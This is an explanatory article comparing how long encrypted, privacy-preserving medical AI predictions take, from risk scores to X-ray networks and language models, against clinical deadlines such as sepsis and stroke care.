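A weighted sum remains the easiest thing to compute under encryption, however many inputs it has. In *Secure Multicenter Medical Model Inference from Homomorphic Encryption*, Chen, Yang and colleagues tested for bladder cancer using 342,669 chemical markers on a patient's DNA and got an answer in one second on a 24-core server processor. Their largest model uses only nine of the markers, so the server can ignore most of the encrypted blocks. The hospital could save time by sending only those nine, but it would then learn which markers the model uses.

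All three versions of this model separated patients perfectly in the test data, including one that used a single marker. This result is suspicious because the samples came from two public collections, and the model may have learned to tell the collections apart.

Small neural networks took longer. For breast tumours described by nine values, a network built from polynomials answered in 2 seconds, while one that used more complicated functions took 204 seconds. For sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, the polynomial network took 20 to 22 seconds and the other took 61 seconds. Encryption lowered accuracy by at most about 4 percentage points. The times apply when the parties are honest but curious, meaning they follow the protocol but try to learn what they can from the data they see. They seem to exclude the time spent sending data between the parties.

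Decision trees take a similar amount of time. The encrypted trees for spinal surgery took 7.6 seconds per query. *Signed Dyadic Path Encoding for Efficient Non-Interactive Private Decision Tree Evaluation* (November 2026) made single trees of up to four levels 1.5 to 1.9 times faster than an earlier method, mainly by roughly halving the number of the most computationally intensive encrypted operations.

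### Image networks

Running an image network on encrypted data now takes seconds rather than minutes, at least on special hardware. *NPUFHE* (2026) ran a 20-layer network on an encrypted photograph in 9.87 seconds on a Huawei AI chip. One core of an ordinary processor needed 810.7 seconds, but a server processor has dozens of cores, so this comparison overstates the chip's advantage. The photographs were also only 32 by 32 pixels, and an X-ray of 224 by 224 pixels has 49 times as many pixels.

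Zhang, Liu and colleagues tested their system on real chest X-rays, and a diagnosis took 171 seconds. The system splits each image into secret shares for two servers, one that holds the model and one at a cloud provider. The servers must not collude. In a separate test, the encrypted ResNet-50 alone took 122 seconds. That is about eight times as long as the fastest two-party result for that network, which Yu and colleagues got with an accelerator chip.

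| System | Hardware | Connection | Time | Accuracy, encrypted | Accuracy, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *NPUFHE*, tiny photographs | Huawei Ascend chip | One round, not timed | 9.9 s | 92.2% | 92.4% |
| Yu and colleagues, full-sized photographs | Accelerator chip in the server | Simulated | 14.6 s | 0.2 points lower | – |
| Zhang, Liu and colleagues, chest X-rays | NVIDIA A100 graphics processor | 10 gigabits per second | 171 s | 75.6% | – |

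The 75.6% doesn't show how much accuracy was lost to encryption, because there is no unencrypted result to compare it with. The threat models also differ. In *NPUFHE*, only the query is encrypted, and the server can read its own model's weights. A server that cheats could return a wrong diagnosis, but it couldn't read the image. The other two systems need both sides to follow the protocol. Protecting them against cheating would probably make them several times slower, as it did with *CryptDough*.

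### Language models

Hospitals keep much of their information as text, but transformers, the networks behind today's language models, are much harder to run on encrypted data. According to *AEGIS* (2026), running the language model BERT on 128 encrypted tokens takes four A100 graphics processors, because the encrypted numbers don't fit in the memory of one. A token is a word or part of a word, so 128 tokens is about a hundred words, much shorter than most discharge letters.

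Writing text is slower still, since the model has to run again for every token. Kanpak and Unat (2026), in *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding*, ran GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, with the whole process encrypted on the server. Each token took 544 seconds on an NVIDIA H100, down from 4,715 before they optimised the program. A 100-word answer of about 130 tokens would take almost 20 hours.

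On 30 November 2026, the company Belfort introduced Bel-0, which runs a much larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, on encrypted text. It produces two tokens per second, according to De Poorter (2026), in *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer*. At that speed, the same 100-word answer would take about 65 seconds, though a long patient record would add processing time before the first word. Llama's weights are public, so Bel-0 only has to hide the patient's text. The system is a research preview, and De Poorter does not report its accuracy on medical questions.

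Zhang, Liu and colleagues avoid the problem by encrypting only the X-ray and letting an ordinary language model read the request. They argue that requests typically contain little sensitive information, but this is doubtful in medicine. In their own example, a person asks for help finding problems in "my chest scan", which already tells the provider something about that person's health.

### What a faster system gives up

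Encrypting only part of the calculation can save time. In *PrivDNN*, the company encrypts a few of its network's filters (the small pattern detectors in an image network) and sends the network to the hospital. The hospital runs the unencrypted part itself, disguises the encrypted filters' outputs with random factors, and sends them to the company to decrypt. The hospital then finishes the calculation, and the image never leaves the hospital. Processing a batch of 5,000 handwritten digits took 190 seconds, compared with 5,647 seconds for a fully encrypted network.

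This requires the company to give away most of its weights. In one test, an attacker had 100 labelled pictures of traffic signs and a network with half the filters in its first two layers encrypted. The attacker retrained the missing part and reached 86% accuracy. Training from scratch on the same pictures gave 28%, and the original network had 94%. Encrypting three quarters of those filters reduced the attacker's accuracy to 69%. *PrivDNN* assumes that the hospital has little labelled data of its own, but many hospitals have far more than 100 labelled X-rays.

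*Encrypt What Matters* (2026) encrypts only part of the image instead. Encrypting just a region of 32 by 32 pixels cut the computing time for one network from 4,518 seconds to 251. On a chest X-ray, the unencrypted part could show a pacemaker or an enlarged heart, and the choice of region would reveal where the doctor suspects disease.

A safer division gives the hospital a public network and encrypts only the company's final step, as *Gecko* does, though the company then can't keep improvements to the public part secret. Moskalewicz and Cyganek (2026) used this division for small patches of tissue images in *Hybrid Privacy-preserving Histopathological Image Classification Using Fully Homomorphic Encryption*. On a desktop processor, 100 patches took 29.9 seconds, and compressing each patch's 768 features to 350 cut this to 13.8 seconds. With compression, accuracy stayed at about 98.6% on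 bowel tissue but fell from 90.3% to 87.7% on one set of breast tissue images. Of two related systems, *Privacy-Preserving Federated Vision Transformer Learning Leveraging Lightweight Homomorphic Encryption in Medical AI* took 66 milliseconds per tissue image without a graphics processor, and *PRICE* was equally accurate with and without encryption on five sets of images.

*Privacy-Preserving Collaborative Medical Image Segmentation Using Latent Transform Networks* (2026) describes a method that takes 19 milliseconds per query, faster than any of the encrypted networks above, because it doesn't use encryption. Each hospital sends transformed features of an image, and the server returns features that the hospital uses to outline organs or tumours. Certain attacks on the method failed, but it has no mathematical guarantee of privacy.

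Using graphics processors or specialized chips keeps the full encryption, but the hardware costs money and may require changes to the model. *FEnc²* (2026) runs large image networks on graphics processors and replaces each ReLU with a quadratic function. One of the methods it was compared with ran out of memory on the larger networks.

In March 2026, Intel demonstrated Heracles, a chip built for homomorphic encryption. Itdaily's *Intel Heracles chip keeps your secrets* describes it as a prototype that is up to 5,547 times faster than a 24-core Xeon processor. That figure can't be applied to a whole prediction, because the chip may not speed up every step. If 1% of the time goes on steps it can't speed up, the prediction becomes at most 100 times faster. Network traffic limits the gain in the same way, as Yu and colleagues found with their accelerator. The Stack's *Is fully homomorphic encryption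 cryptography's holy grail inching closer to mainstream use* also names delay as an obstacle for business customers.

The other common objection is that encryption takes too much expertise, and better software helps with that. Google's HEIR compiler turns an ordinary program into one that works on encrypted data. *Updates on HEIR, the homomorphic encryption compiler project* (Math ∩ Programming, 2026) describes its use on four small trained models.

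### One patient or a whole list

A system can process many patients per hour and still leave each of them with a long wait. In *Towards Deep Encrypted Training* (2026), a group of 64 tiny photographs took 691 seconds, or 10.8 seconds per image, but no result is available until the whole group is finished. With 512 images, the average fell to 8.9 seconds and the wait rose to about 76 minutes. Filling a group also takes time, since a hospital that takes an X-ray every five minutes needs more than five hours to collect 64.

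The cancer study shows when grouping patients saves time. The usual method takes about 598 seconds whether it handles one patient or thousands, while the packing method of Sarkar and colleagues takes about 0.086 seconds per patient in a large group. By these figures, the usual method becomes faster at around 7,000 patients, so it might suit a national screening programme but not a doctor with one patient. *SecureBadger* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has separate modes for large groups and for quick single answers.

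The next table shows what one set of machines could do in an eight-hour night, if each system ran without a break.

| System | Wait for an answer | Patients or images per night |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer type, one patient at a time | 1.08 s | 26,700 |
| Cancer type, groups of 543 | 47 s | 334,000 |
| Trees for spinal surgery | 7.6 s | 3,800 |
| ResNet50, Yu and colleagues | 14.6 s | 1,970 |
| Chest X-ray, Zhang, Liu and colleagues | 171 s | 168 |
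| Chest X-ray, CrypTFlow2 | 15 min | 32 |

Renting more machines increases the figures in the last column but doesn't make any single answer faster. If an emergency department takes an X-ray every ten minutes and each prediction takes 15 minutes, one pair of machines falls further and further behind. Two pairs can keep up, but every patient still waits 15 minutes.

### The clinical clock

Sepsis, one of the diseases Chen, Yang and colleagues tested, is a poor fit for their view that real-time performance is less critical in diagnosis. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign's 2021 guidelines recommend antibiotics within an hour when doctors suspect septic shock. A single encrypted prediction takes 20 or 61 seconds, which fits easily into that hour. Continuous monitoring is harder, because checking 20 intensive-care patients one after another at 20 seconds each takes 400 seconds, so one server couldn't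 check them all every five minutes.

| Decision | Time available | What could fit now |
|---|---|---|
| Chest pain in an emergency department | 10 minutes from arrival to a doctor's reading of the heart trace, in the 2021 American guidelines | Risk scores and small networks |
| Suspected septic shock | 1 hour to antibiotics | Risk scores and small networks |
| Possible stroke | 20 minutes from the end of the brain scan to its reading, in long-standing US targets | Fast image networks, if several machines share the scan |
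| Consultation | Often 10 to 15 minutes | Scores, trees and most single images |
| Routine X-ray report | Hours or days | Any of the X-ray systems |
| Overnight risk list | Until the morning round | Anything that gets through the list |

The prediction can take only part of each time limit, because staff also have to take the measurements, read the result and act on it. The stroke limit is tighter than it looks because a brain scan might have 30 slices to process. One machine would need over seven minutes at 14.6 seconds per slice, and almost an hour and a half at 171 seconds per slice.

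In a consultation, the answer should arrive before the patient leaves, which is the test Attema and colleagues set for their HIV system. Their system took 24 minutes, which was too long, and HE-OFT's seven minutes for a label would be borderline. Predicting a cancer type in one second or a surgical risk in eight is fast enough. Analyzing an X-ray in 15 or 20 seconds should be too, given a fast connection and the right hardware.

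An overnight list of patients at risk of returning to hospital is the easiest use. The models are usually weighted sums or trees, the data are ready in the evening, and nobody is waiting for the result. At the speed of the spinal surgery trees, one machine could score 1,000 patients in a little over two hours. A slow image network could also handle routine X-rays if the hospital rented enough machines, although most of those patients would gain little from a faster answer.

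Lin and colleagues object that encryption needs too much computation for real-time feedback. This is wrong for scores, small trees and systems that encrypt only the last layer of a network. The objection was fair for large image networks in 2021 but is now out of date for hospitals with accelerators. It still largely holds for long medical texts, despite Bel-0, and it holds where the hospital insists on protection against parties who cheat. These conclusions rest on laboratory times, and a busy hospital network would probably add to them.

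Some alarms have to sound within seconds, for example when a patient's heart stops. Even a one-second encrypted prediction is a bad choice for these alarms, because a broken connection would silence them. The hospital needs a model that runs at the bedside, but it can still use encryption to train that model with other hospitals. *Privacy-Preserving Framework for Multi-Institutional Medical Time-Series Analysis via Homomorphic Encryption* (2026) trained a model this way on intensive-care data, at about a minute per training step. The model predicted deaths in hospital with an AUROC of 0.848, compared with 0.840 for an ordinary network trained on the pooled data. An authorised party, which could be the hospital, receives the finished model unencrypted.
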